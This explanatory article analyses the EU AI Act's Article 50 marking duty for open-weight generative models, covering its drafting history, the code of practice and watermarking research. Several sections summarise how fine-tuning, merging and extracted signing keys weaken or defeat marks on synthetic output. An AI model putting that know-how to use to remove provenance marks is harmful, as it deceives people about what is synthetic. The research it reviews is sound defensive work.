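# Should open-weight generative models be exempt from the EU AI Act's Article 50 marking duties?

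## What the AI Act says about marking and open-source systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties according to risk, banning a few uses, closely regulating "high-risk" ones such as recruitment, and leaving most others alone. Article 50 adds transparency duties. Under one of them, anyone who offers a generative AI system in Europe must mark the text, images, audio and video it produces so that software can recognise them as synthetic. The Act generally exempts open-source systems from its rules, but not from this one. Developers, campaigners and officials have argued over whether the duty suits models that anyone can download and change.

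Suppose a laboratory trains an image model and uploads its weights, the trained parameters that determine what the model produces, to a public site such as Hugging Face. A stranger downloads the file, runs it on a home computer with free software, and posts a realistic, unmarked picture of a politician taking a bribe. Whether anyone has breached Article 50 depends on how the Act classifies the file, the software used to run it, the laboratory and the stranger.

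### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

The laboratory has made its model open-weight by uploading the file, so anyone can download and run it. The model is open-source only if its licence is free enough. Recital 102 of the Act (recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law) describes a licence under which users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the work. Many open-weight models carry stricter terms, and the French consultancy inno3's *Open Source and AI* gives Meta's LLaMA as an example. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, requires more than the Act does. Kazeeva (2026) points out in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* that the Initiative's 2024 definition requires the training code and detailed information about the training data, while the Act's provisions on open-source models require public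 weights and information on architecture and usage. Kazeeva also finds recital 102 muddled, because one sentence can be read as saying that a model qualifies if its weights are published, and the next as saying that it depends on the terms of the licence.

Article 50 applies to AI systems, and a model alone is not a system, however freely it is licensed. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 position paper by the research group EleutherAI and five other organisations, explains that a model turns an input into an output, deployment software manages the inputs and outputs, and the two together constitute an AI system. A laboratory that releases its weights inside a ready-to-use image generator has plainly released a system, while one that uploads only the weights has arguably released just a component. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation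 of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) take this view of bare weights.

Under Article 3(3), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or commissions one, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name or brand. The definition covers free products as well as paid ones, so a laboratory that gives its system away still has a provider's duties, even if its offices are in California. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, such as a newspaper or an advertising agency.

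Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI systems in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The European Commission counts even deepfakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity as such activity. Someone who regularly earned money from such pictures would lose the exemption. It covers only deployers' duties, so the provider of a system that people use at home must still comply.

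Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI output with a machine-readable sign. Deployers have a separate labelling duty under Article 50(4), which requires them to tell people that a deepfake is artificial, or that AI wrote a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Among other exceptions, the labelling duty is lighter for satire and art, and does not apply to text that has passed human review and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

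So nobody has to label the politician's picture. The only mark the Act could have required is a machine-readable one, which a provider must add. If the laboratory released a model without a system, there may be no provider to add it.

### Article 50(2), clause by clause

In the consolidated text that Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, image, video or text must give the outputs a mark that machines can read, and must make them detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". The duty explicitly covers general-purpose systems, such as chatbots that serve many ends. Outputs must be both marked and detectable, so a mark that no available tool could read would not be enough. The duty applies to a system's outputs. A company that runs its image generator as an online service controls every output, whereas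 downloadable software produces its outputs on other people's machines, but the wording makes no allowance for this difference.

Article 50 also requires the provider's technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but it does not define these four terms. In ordinary usage, an effective mark lets a checker recognise synthetic content, an interoperable one works with other companies' tools, a robust one survives cropping, compression or tampering, and a reliable one seldom produces a false result. When judging feasibility, providers take into account the "specificities and limitations of various types of content", the costs, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which technical standards may reflect. Content type matters because a photograph has millions of pixels in which to hide a signal, while a two-line text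 message has almost no room for one.

The feasibility clause qualifies how good the marking must be, but not the requirement to mark. A developer can argue that no known watermark withstands a determined person who holds the weights, and that the law therefore requires less robustness. It is much harder to argue that the clause allows a system to mark nothing. The list of considerations also omits how a system is released, so openness can count only indirectly, through cost or the state of the art.

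The marking duty has three exceptions, none of which depends on a system's licence. It does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning, or where the law authorises its use against crime.

Recital 133 names techniques that a provider can use, alone or in combination:

- Metadata is information about origin that travels in the file alongside the content.
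- A watermark is an imperceptible signal woven into the content itself.
- A fingerprint is a compact description of an output, which the provider stores and later compares with a file that someone wants to check.
- Logging means keeping a record of what the system has generated.

The recital also mentions cryptographic proof of provenance, and it allows for marking inside the model to help whoever builds a system on it. Fingerprints and logs work only if the provider sees the output, and the laboratory never sees what the stranger generates on a home computer. Metadata, or a watermark that separate software adds after generation, will be missing if the stranger leaves that software out. The only remaining option is a watermark that the weights themselves produce, and its durability has to be tested by experiment.

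### What the open-source exemption covers

Article 2(12), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, provides that the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences". The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, systems prohibited under Article 5, or systems that fall under Article 50. An open-source image generator falls under Article 50, so its provider must mark the output.

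It also leaves the exemption with little effect. inno3 calls the exemption "purely formal" because it covers only systems of minimal or no risk, which have no specific obligations anyway. That is nearly right, but Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. It originally required them to see to their staff's understanding of AI, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, softened this to a duty to take measures that support it. For an ordinary image or text generator, Article 50 is therefore almost the only source of duties that an open-source exemption could remove, so extending the exemption to Article 50 would give it most of its practical effect.

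The chapter on general-purpose AI models gives open-source developers more tangible exemptions. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and others build them into their own systems. Their providers must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities and supply information to companies that build on the model. Article 53(2) lifts both duties for a model released under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, provided that its weights and the information on its architecture and usage are public. Article 54(6) exempts non-EU providers of such models from appointing a representative in the EU. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists an exemption in Article 25(4), which concerns suppliers of components for high-risk systems.

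The relief does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with very large amounts of computation. Every provider of a general-purpose model must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Recital 103 also excludes components that are sold or otherwise monetised from the open-source exceptions.

The reason for relieving open models of paperwork does not carry over to marking. As inno3 observes of the duty to inform other developers, publishing the weights and accompanying information already gives them much of what the documentation would contain. But publication does not help someone looking at a picture tell whether a camera took it. An exemption from Article 50(2) therefore needs a different argument, for instance that marks in open systems are too easy to remove or too costly to build.

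The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small and medium-sized companies. These limits apply regardless of the licence.

### How Article 50 came to be outside the exemption

*Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), an analysis by the European digital-policy organisation Open Future, found no provision on open source in the Commission's proposal of April 2021 or in the position that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted in December 2022. inno3 dates the open-source exclusion to the earliest versions of the Act, but Open Future was comparing the drafts at the time, and Kazeeva also traces the exclusion to Parliament. The Council's text did mention open source in one place, in order to include it. EleutherAI and its co-signatories noted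 that the text's definition of general-purpose systems could cover components "including as open source software".

Parliament added the exemption for open-source components, which never covered components marketed as part of systems subject to the transparency duties. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, two committees approved the exemption on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The new Article 2(5e) exempted "AI components provided under free and open-source licences" from the Act, unless a provider placed them on the market as part of a high-risk system or a system under Title II (the prohibitions) or Title IV (the transparency duties that later became Article 50).

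Title IV was narrower when Parliament decided to keep open-source systems under the transparency rules. Open Future describes it as requiring disclosure to users of systems that interact with people, recognise emotions, categorise people biometrically or generate deepfakes. These are all duties to inform people. The duty on providers to put machine-readable marks in output was added only in later negotiations, so Parliament was addressing undisclosed chatbots and deepfakes rather than the marking of downloadable models' output.

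Open-source groups complained about how little the exemption covered. In May 2023 Open Future objected that its limits, taken together, narrowed it severely and left hardly any room for systems that were neither foundation models (Parliament's term for large models adaptable to many tasks) nor in direct contact with people. It proposed lighter rules for open foundation models but did not ask Parliament to drop the exception for transparency duties. Others worried more about upstream work, the components that other developers build on. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might regulate upstream projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems". In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future jointly asked for a clear definition of AI components, assurance that developing components together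 and sharing them in public repositories would trigger no duties, and a research exception that allowed limited testing in real conditions. They also asked for an AI Office that worked with the open-source community and for proportionate rules on foundation models.

In the paper they signed, EleutherAI and the other groups listed the continued coverage of systems with transparency obligations among Parliament's "helpful provisions" because it reduced the risk of loopholes. They did not request an exemption from the transparency title. They also accepted Parliament's extra requirements for generative foundation models, in Article 28b(4), as part of a baseline for all foundation models put into service or made available on the market. This is good evidence that the groups were willing to accept disclosure duties for open-source systems, but weak evidence of their position on marking, which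 was not yet in Title IV.

Kazeeva reports that in September 2023 Meta wanted to remove Parliament's exclusion of foundation models from the open-source exemption and to extend the exemption to "similarly permissive licences". The final Act goes some way towards the first request by giving partial relief to general-purpose models without systemic risk, but it does not extend the exemption to the wider class of licences.

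Parliament, Council and Commission settled the text in five rounds of negotiation between June and December 2023. The final Article 2(12) exempts systems, whereas Parliament's version had exempted components. Under Parliament's wording, weights released on their own would have been exempt as a component unless they counted as a foundation model, as a large image model might well have. The final exemption does not mention weights, and the laboratory's position depends on whether what it uploaded counts as a system.

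The official record gives no reason for keeping Article 50 systems outside the exemption. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the Presidency's note presenting the deal to member states, covers fourteen main elements of the compromise but mentions neither the open-source exemption nor the marking duty. Open Future came closest to an explanation in May 2023, when it commented that the limits stop open-source development from serving as a loophole. This reading is plausible and matches what the open-source groups wrote two months later, but Open Future was an outsider commenting on a draft that did not yet require providers to mark anything.

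## Whether a mark survives the release of the weights

The laboratory in the earlier example could put a mark on the finished picture, in the process that generates it, or in the model's weights. Only a mark in the weights comes with the model when the stranger downloads it. But the stranger can also change the weights, so the mark is useful only if it survives the changes people make. Researchers have tested this for images and, in more detail, for text.

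### Three places for a mark

The simplest method is to mark the picture after the model has produced it. Software adds metadata to the file or slightly alters some of the pixels, but someone running the model at home can leave that software out. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator whose watermark depended on a single line of public source code.

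A developer can also add the mark during sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the weights determine a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a separate program, the sampler, picks one. A watermark in the sampler makes it pick certain tokens more often. Image generators start from random noise, and a developer can hide a pattern in that noise. In both cases the weights stay the same, and the mark depends on software that a local user controls. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that a small comparison of text watermarks needed little more than an open-weight model, public tools and a configuration flag, which is set by whoever runs the model.

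A developer can put the mark in the weights by changing the parameters so that ordinary sampling produces marked output. The first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking called this structural marking. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) compared text watermarks for a company whose model has been stolen. They found that marks in the weights survived the theft and marks in the sampler did not. Publishing the weights gives other people the same file a thief would get, so the result also applies to open-weight models.

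### How a detector reads a weakened mark

An illustrative example shows what it means for a text watermark to fade. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens select part of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the watermark makes the model slightly more likely to choose favoured tokens. A detector that has the key reconstructs the selections and counts the favoured tokens. Let T be the number of tokens in the text, g the number that were favoured, and γ the fraction of the vocabulary that is favoured at each step. A text written without the watermark should contain about γT favoured tokens, and the detector calculates how far the count exceeds that:

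z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

Suppose a model's watermark favours half the vocabulary. In a 200-token text, chance alone would give about 100 favoured tokens, but the marked model produces 130, a z-score of about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high, so the detector flags the text. Someone then trains the model further on ordinary text, and the count in a new 200-token text falls to 108. The z-score is now about 1.1, which roughly one unmarked text in seven would reach. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts requires a z-score of about 2.3, so it misses the second text.

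The weakened mark is still there, since 54% of the tokens are favoured. At that rate, a text of about 850 tokens would score 2.3. A 50-token message from the original marked model, with 65% of its tokens favoured, would score only 2.1.

Length also matters in the final code of practice, which appeared in June 2026. Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield, one of the code's co-chairs, described a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which the drafters had discussed with major providers. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that she was answering critics who feared that watermarks make writing worse, and that she said quality suffers only in very short texts. She did not present 200 tokens as the length at which detection starts to work, so the arithmetic above is a separate reason to treat short texts differently.

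### Image models

Stable Diffusion and similar models first compose a picture in a compressed numerical form, which a component called the decoder turns into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues retrained only the decoder, so that every picture it produced carried the same hidden 48-bit signature. The retraining used fewer than 500 images and took a minute on one graphics processor. A second network reads 48 bits from any picture, and the detector counts how many match the signature. In an unmarked picture, about 24 bits should match by chance.

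The detector caught 99% of marked pictures that had not been edited, 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of those cropped, brightened and compressed. Its threshold was set to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a billion, a rate that was calculated because it was too low to measure.

These figures are for edited pictures from an unaltered model. In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that someone with the weights could remove the mark while keeping the pictures' visual quality. A developer can therefore no longer present this mark as permanent, though it still works when the model is run as released.

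*Cert-LAS* (2026), which marks image models so that their owners can prove ownership, found that a mark did not spoil the model for people who want to adapt it, another possible concern for developers. A marked version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 still learned new subjects and styles through three popular customisation techniques. This finding concerns the model's usefulness, and Article 50(2) would also require the mark to remain detectable in the customised model's pictures.

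### Language models

By early 2025 there were several ways to build a mark into a language model. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, describe and test three of the main ones:

- Gu and colleagues (2024) used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Their student model imitated a teacher with a watermark in its sampler, and so learned to produce marked text without a special sampler.
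- Christ and colleagues (2024) gave every token in the vocabulary a small random bonus or penalty in the model's last layer. The detector adds up the bonuses and penalties of the tokens in a text.
- Block and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a chosen set of existing weights, a method they called GaussMark. The detector checks whether the text fits the model better in the direction of that noise.

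Christ and colleagues also proved that their mark was robust under stated assumptions about what an attacker would do. Gloaguen and colleagues consider those assumptions unrealistic. They add that the mark is easy to remove, regardless of its scores in their tests, because it needs a component that no prominent open model has.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether marks survive the changes people ordinarily make to open models. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Fine-tuning trains a model further, often for a particular task. They marked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, altered it in each of these ways, and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of these passages that the detectors flagged when set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text.

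| Change to the marked model | Distilled mark | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |

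With only 100 passages per test, gaps of a few points between methods mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Quantisation hardly affected the marks, while full fine-tuning on general text ruined them. Pruning, which deletes some of the weights, did little damage to the two marks it was tested on.

How well the marks survived depended heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. Many people use LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. After 2,500 steps of LoRA on mathematics, the detectors still caught between 95% and 99% of general passages, though the marks were noticeably weaker in mathematical text.

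Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to make a distilled mark last longer by training a model based on the much smaller GPT-2 on about 9 billion tokens of marked text instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection was 84%, compared with 73% for the standard version. That is a modest gain for more than 200 times the data, and they doubt the method would be practical for large models.

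### The methods of 2026

Merging is popular because it takes little compute and needs no training data. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. They trained a mark to withstand merging by temporarily blending the marked model with its unmarked original at each training step and correcting the weights so that the blend would also produce marked text. After merging with one common method, detection was on average 25 percentage points higher than for a mark trained by ordinary distillation, and up to 51 points higher. Before merging, the two marks were about equally easy to detect.

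Fine-tuning still made the marks harder to detect. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on German and on mathematics, as a user might. Detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on texts in the subject used for training, and to between 28% and 40% on other texts. These rates were measured with false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts, a stricter standard than the 5% in the table.

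*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) places the mark in the model's last layer, whose weights U turn the internal state h into token scores Uh. The released model has U + ΔW in place of U, so every run adds ΔWh to the scores, raising those of favoured tokens. Which tokens are favoured depends on the meaning of the text so far, which helps the mark survive paraphrasing. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 91% of paraphrased passages from Llama 2, compared with 60% for a distilled mark and 55% for GaussMark.

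OpenStamp caught at least 99% of passages that had not been paraphrased, and quantisation made no real difference. Fine-tuning on web text weakened every mark that Bakshi and colleagues tested, but OpenStamp's remained the easiest to detect. The researchers also trained a marked Llama 2 to follow instructions, as developers commonly do with a base model. The detector still caught every news-style passage, but only 70% of answers to instructions.

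*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) independently tested OpenStamp on Llama 2 and Mistral, both 7-billion-parameter models. Its detector flagged a text if the marked model was at least 100 times as likely as the original to have produced it, a rule that keeps false alarms to at most 1%. The detector caught 94.8% of texts from the unaltered Llama and 85.4% from the unaltered Mistral. After quantisation or pruning, it caught between 85.6% and 94.8%. After 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text, it caught 28.8% for Llama and 11.6% for Mistral, although this training did not change the marked layer.

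These poor results partly reflect the test conditions. The texts were only 64 tokens long, far below the 200-token threshold, and the detection threshold was cautious, with no false alarms in 500 unmarked texts per model. A text from the fine-tuned Llama still outscored an unmarked one about 97% of the time, and one from Mistral did so 93% of the time. The signal was still present but too faint to reach the detection threshold, as in the example with 108 favoured tokens. Longer texts would probably have revealed more of it. Shekhar and colleagues also derived a mathematical upper limit on how often a detector could miss marked text from an altered model, but the limit was 100% in all eight cases, so it does not guarantee any detection.

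te Lintelo and colleagues used a feature of newer models called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. They trained the mark into a handful of secretly chosen ones. Across eight models the detector caught 92.5% of texts on average, with a target of 1% false alarms, and the models lost 0.4% of their accuracy on benchmarks. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning it still caught between 60.4% and 65.5%. That looks much better than OpenStamp's results in Shekhar and colleagues' test, but the models and the training differed, so the numbers do not establish which mark is more durable.

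The detectors for both OpenStamp and the mixture-of-experts mark compare the marked model with the unmarked original, which the developer must keep secret. This is a practical drawback under a law that requires output to be detectable, because outsiders depend on the developer to run the check. Bakshi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot be used on a model whose original weights are already public. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that Article 50 does not require a shared test, an independent audit or a detector outside the vendor's control.

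Two papers from October 2026 tested whether marks in synthetic speech survive edits to the sound. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GAMW*, added a mark before the system produced the final sound wave. They recovered its hidden bits more accurately than the best competing method, by 9.2 percentage points after single edits and 23.5 after combined ones. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) compares marks added to finished speech with marks built into its generation. After compression with the common Opus format, the score of AudioSeal, which marks finished speech, fell from 1.000 to 0.431, while the paper's two built-in marks scored at least 0.998. However, a different mark for finished speech scored 0.965, and some older built-in marks did much worse, so building a mark in does not by itself make it robust. Neither result concerns altered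 weights, so the two papers don't show whether audio marks survive in open models.

### Determined users and ordinary ones

Together, the experiments support the claim that a determined user with the weights can remove a mark or make it very hard to detect. But people who run a marked model unchanged produce marked output by default, and so do people who run a quantised copy to fit it on a home computer. The stranger with the picture of the politician would have to know about the mark and take the trouble to remove it. The experiments therefore don't justify the conclusion, which critics of marking sometimes draw, that marks in open models achieve nothing.

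A better objection is that ordinary users can lose the mark by accident. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads, as evidence that people routinely share edited versions of open models. Someone who downloads a popular fine-tuned version may get a model whose mark has faded, and will have no way of noticing. The value of a mark therefore depends on what share of output comes from original or quantised weights rather than heavily retrained ones, and none of these experiments measures that share.

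Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, audited 50 widely used image generators before the marking duty applied, when marks mostly depended on separate software. They made at least two pictures with each system, one of "A PhD student" and one a deliberate deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and known watermarks, and read the providers' documentation and any available code. Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) marked at least some of their pictures.

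| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems that marked some or all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 |
| Product connected to another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Other companies' models under the seller's own brand | 15 | 3 |

The Hugging Face group most closely resembles the case of open weights. It included five popular open models, among them three versions of Stable Diffusion, which visitors could try directly on the model's page. None of the five produced a detectable mark. Yet Rijsbosch and colleagues did find a watermark in DreamStudio, a product run by Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Many other products built on models from Stability AI or its competitor Black Forest Labs also lacked the watermark that the two companies supplied with some of their models. The most likely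 explanation is that the people who built these products never ran the marking software, so the watermark was missing without any attack to remove it.

The audit may have missed some marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not detect watermarks that had no public detection tool, and the way they saved images may have removed the metadata from some systems' output. Twelve of the 19 systems used metadata, which is easily lost, and only eight used an invisible watermark (Google's Gemini used both).

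Few companies supply the underlying models, so Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that if those companies built in marks that were hard to bypass, the businesses using their models would no longer have to add their own. A business would instead have to remove the mark to produce unmarked output. This is the best argument for marking the weights, and it holds even if experts can defeat the mark. But it applies only to future releases, because no later duty on the developer can add a mark to the unmarked copies of Stable Diffusion already on other people's computers.

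## The dispute in the drafting of the code of practice

Article 50 requires providers to mark AI output but does not prescribe a method, so the European Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice. Providers that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following its measures. The code cannot exempt open-source systems from Article 50 or extend Article 50 to models released without a system. But the experts had to decide what signatories who publish weights should do, and in six months they replaced a firm requirement with a recommendation.

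### Three versions of the rule

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* was the strictest version. It appeared on 17 December 2025 after a consultation that drew 187 written submissions. Under Measure 1.3, signatories who released "open-weight AI models or systems" would build structural marking into the weights during training. Measure 1.4 required any signatory who provided a generative model, open or closed, to add machine-readable marking before putting it on the market. Both measures applied regardless of the licence. The law firm Cooley's note *EU AI Act* (2025) pointed out that the draft included open-weight models despite their exemptions elsewhere in the Act.

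The stated purpose of Measure 1.3 was to help businesses that build systems on open weights. The draft did not mention people who run models at home, although the main argument for the measure later concerned them. Even the stated purpose was muddled, because the mark was supposed to help these businesses comply with Measure 2.2, which required the models' providers, not the businesses, to supply detectors.

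The draft's glossary also described the security of structural marking in a downloadable model as "inherently limited", because the watermarking key has to come with the model, at least implicitly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the key secret, but anyone who downloads a model also gets whatever produces the mark, and can study it and try to undo it.

The second draft came out on 5 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. It dropped Measure 1.3 as a separate rule and only encouraged model providers to add marking. In their introduction to the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues explained that they had made the elements "going beyond the scope of the AI Act obligations" voluntary, but they did not list them. This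 explanation fits Measure 1.4, which the draft kept as a recommendation, better than it fits the dropped Measure 1.3.

Technical failure does not seem to be why the drafters dropped the measure. Two months later, the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) still listed structural marking as one of five available methods. The others were watermarking, metadata, logging and the detection of unmarked AI text.

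The Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026. The table compares the three versions.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Mandatory mark, built in during training | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Generative models in general | Mandatory marking before release | Recommendation to add marking | Recommendation to add watermarking |
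| Removal of marks by users | Mandatory prohibition in the terms or documentation | Mandatory prohibition, but a notice in the documentation is enough under an open licence | As in the second draft, but only for metadata |

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) keeps a concession to open source that depends on the licence. Signatories must normally prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks. For systems and models under free and open-source licences, they need only tell users in the documentation about this "best practice", which the second draft had called a "requirement". An open-weight model with a stricter licence does not qualify, even if anyone can download it.

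The final code's advice on watermarking is less suited to open weights than the first draft's. It describes adding a watermark during inference, when the model is run, or after generation, and no longer lists training as an option. A mark in the weights would still appear during inference, so the wording does not rule it out. But a developer could also follow the advice by putting a watermark in the sampler, and a home user can run the model without that watermark. The code's list of changes that a mark should withstand covers edits to the content, such as cropping and paraphrasing, but does not mention fine-tuning or merging the model.

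Signatories must digitally sign their metadata and keep the signing key confidential, except where this is impossible, "for example in a local deployment scenario". An open-source image generator that runs on a home computer fits this description. If its download includes the signing key, users may be able to extract the key and sign false metadata.

The final code also helps businesses that build on other people's models. Under the second draft, a business could rely on another supplier's mark only if that supplier had adhered to the code and demonstrated compliance. The final code drops that condition, though the business remains responsible for its system's output. An app's provider can therefore rely on the mark in an open model whose developer hasn't signed the code. A developer who releases only a model may sign, and the commitments then apply to the model "as appropriate".

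### The open-source objections

The best account of the open-source objections comes from an opponent, WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works on video evidence and media authenticity. In its response to the second draft, WITNESS asked the chairs to reinsert Measure 1.3 and urged them not to remove it "in response to open-source community pushback". It described the objections as mainly about technical feasibility and the limits of marks in weights, and considered them legitimate, but did not name anyone who had raised them. It is therefore unclear from this account whether any group wanted a full exemption from Article 50(2) or only opposed Measure 1.3.

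Elsewhere, open-source organisations asked for less than full exemption. In 2023 GitHub recommended a "tailored exemption" from the Act that would take account of the risks of some AI systems, and its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, spoke in Brussels about the need to exempt developers. This broad request concerned the Act as a whole and came before the marking duty. The joint paper that GitHub signed with EleutherAI and others that July did not ask for an exemption from the transparency rules.

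Guides for developers take the same position. Linux Foundation Europe warns that the open-source exemptions "are not blank cheques". Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* recommends, among other tools, watermarking in Gradio, the company's software for building web interfaces to models. A mark added in the interface is part of the finished system and is not distributed with the weights. An organisation could therefore support this kind of marking and oppose Measure 1.3 without contradicting itself.

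Fine-tuning weakens marks so badly that developers can reasonably object that they cannot promise a mark in the weights will last. This is a weak argument against marking the weights at all, however, because unaltered and quantised copies keep the mark. The developers' objection about liability is stronger, because Measure 1.3 left open whether a signatory would also be liable for copies that third parties had retrained outside its control. The drafters could have settled this by limiting the duty to the weights as released.

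The objection about legal scope was harder to answer. Article 50(2) applies to providers of systems, and the final code uses "will" for measures that a signatory must meet to comply with it. Saying that bare weights "will" carry a mark would have implied that Article 50(2) already required this, which its wording does not support. However, Measure 1.3 also covered open-weight systems, whose providers do have a marking duty. The drafters could have kept the rule for systems and deleted its reference to models. Instead, an open-weight system now falls under the same general rule as a closed one, and its provider may put the watermark in software that users can remove.

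Small developers also worried about cost. Piracy Monitor's *EC AI Office*, an account of the third round of workshops in spring 2026, reports that smaller companies feared large platforms could handle watermarking, detection and compliance more easily. But a mark in the model could save money for small businesses that build on it, so the first draft recommended that they choose models that already marked their output. The model's developer would bear the cost instead.

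Adding the mark takes little effort for some image models, as Fernandez and colleagues showed, but maintaining a detector may take more. Under the final code, signatories must offer a detector free of charge, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. A signatory may replace its detector only if the new one can still detect the old marks, and a signatory that stops offering a detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities. These are considerable commitments for a volunteer project that uploads a model and does no further work on it. A release rule for open weights would have needed lighter commitments or a shared detector.

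Another objection concerns the freedom to modify. The first draft required signatories to prohibit the removal of marks, and a licence with this prohibition might no longer qualify as open under recital 102. The second draft solved this by accepting a notice in the documentation instead. But the prohibition, rather than Measure 1.3, caused the conflict with open licences. A developer can build a mark into the weights and still let everyone retrain the model, even if retraining removes the mark.

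### WITNESS's case for the measure

WITNESS (2026) had already supported Measure 1.3 in its comments on the first draft. It conceded that AI models were outside the scope of the rules and suggested placing the duties on system providers, but it called marking during training an "enabling condition" because businesses further down the chain could not easily comply without it. In its later submission, WITNESS said Measure 1.3 was within legal scope and referred the chairs to analysis by others. The earlier argument is more convincing, but it supports a recommendation better than a requirement, because a mark in the model can make compliance easier even if the law does not require the model's developer to add one.

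The main argument in the later submission was that commercial services would mark their output, but "individual and informal use of open weights" would carry no obligation at any point in the chain. For example, the personal-use exclusion exempts the stranger with the picture of the politician.

WITNESS is right that no duty on businesses further down the chain can close this gap. Measure 1.3 would have closed only part of it, because someone who wanted unmarked pictures could still use an older model or one from a developer that had not signed the code, which is voluntary.

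WITNESS added that "motivated disinformation actors" operate in this gap and face no friction. But some of them have duties under the Act. For example, a paid propaganda agency within the Act's territorial scope must label its deepfakes, because its activity is not personal. It would probably ignore this duty, but it would also have the motive and the means to remove a mark or find a model without one. Measure 1.3 would therefore have had the least effect on the actors who were WITNESS's main concern.

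The measure would have done more about people who make a deceptive picture on impulse and know nothing about watermarks. WITNESS acknowledged that current marks do not fully resist heavy fine-tuning or merging, but replied, "Imperfect friction is still friction." That is a good answer to anyone who demands a permanent mark. How much the friction helps depends on how much deceptive material comes from casual users of models that still carry their marks, which WITNESS did not estimate in its argument for the measure.

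To make the measure workable, WITNESS proposed dividing the work:

- Developers of base models would add a mark during training.
- Fine-tuners would preserve an existing mark where this was technically feasible.
- Hosting platforms would make sure that the models they distributed kept their marks, or would add suitable ones.

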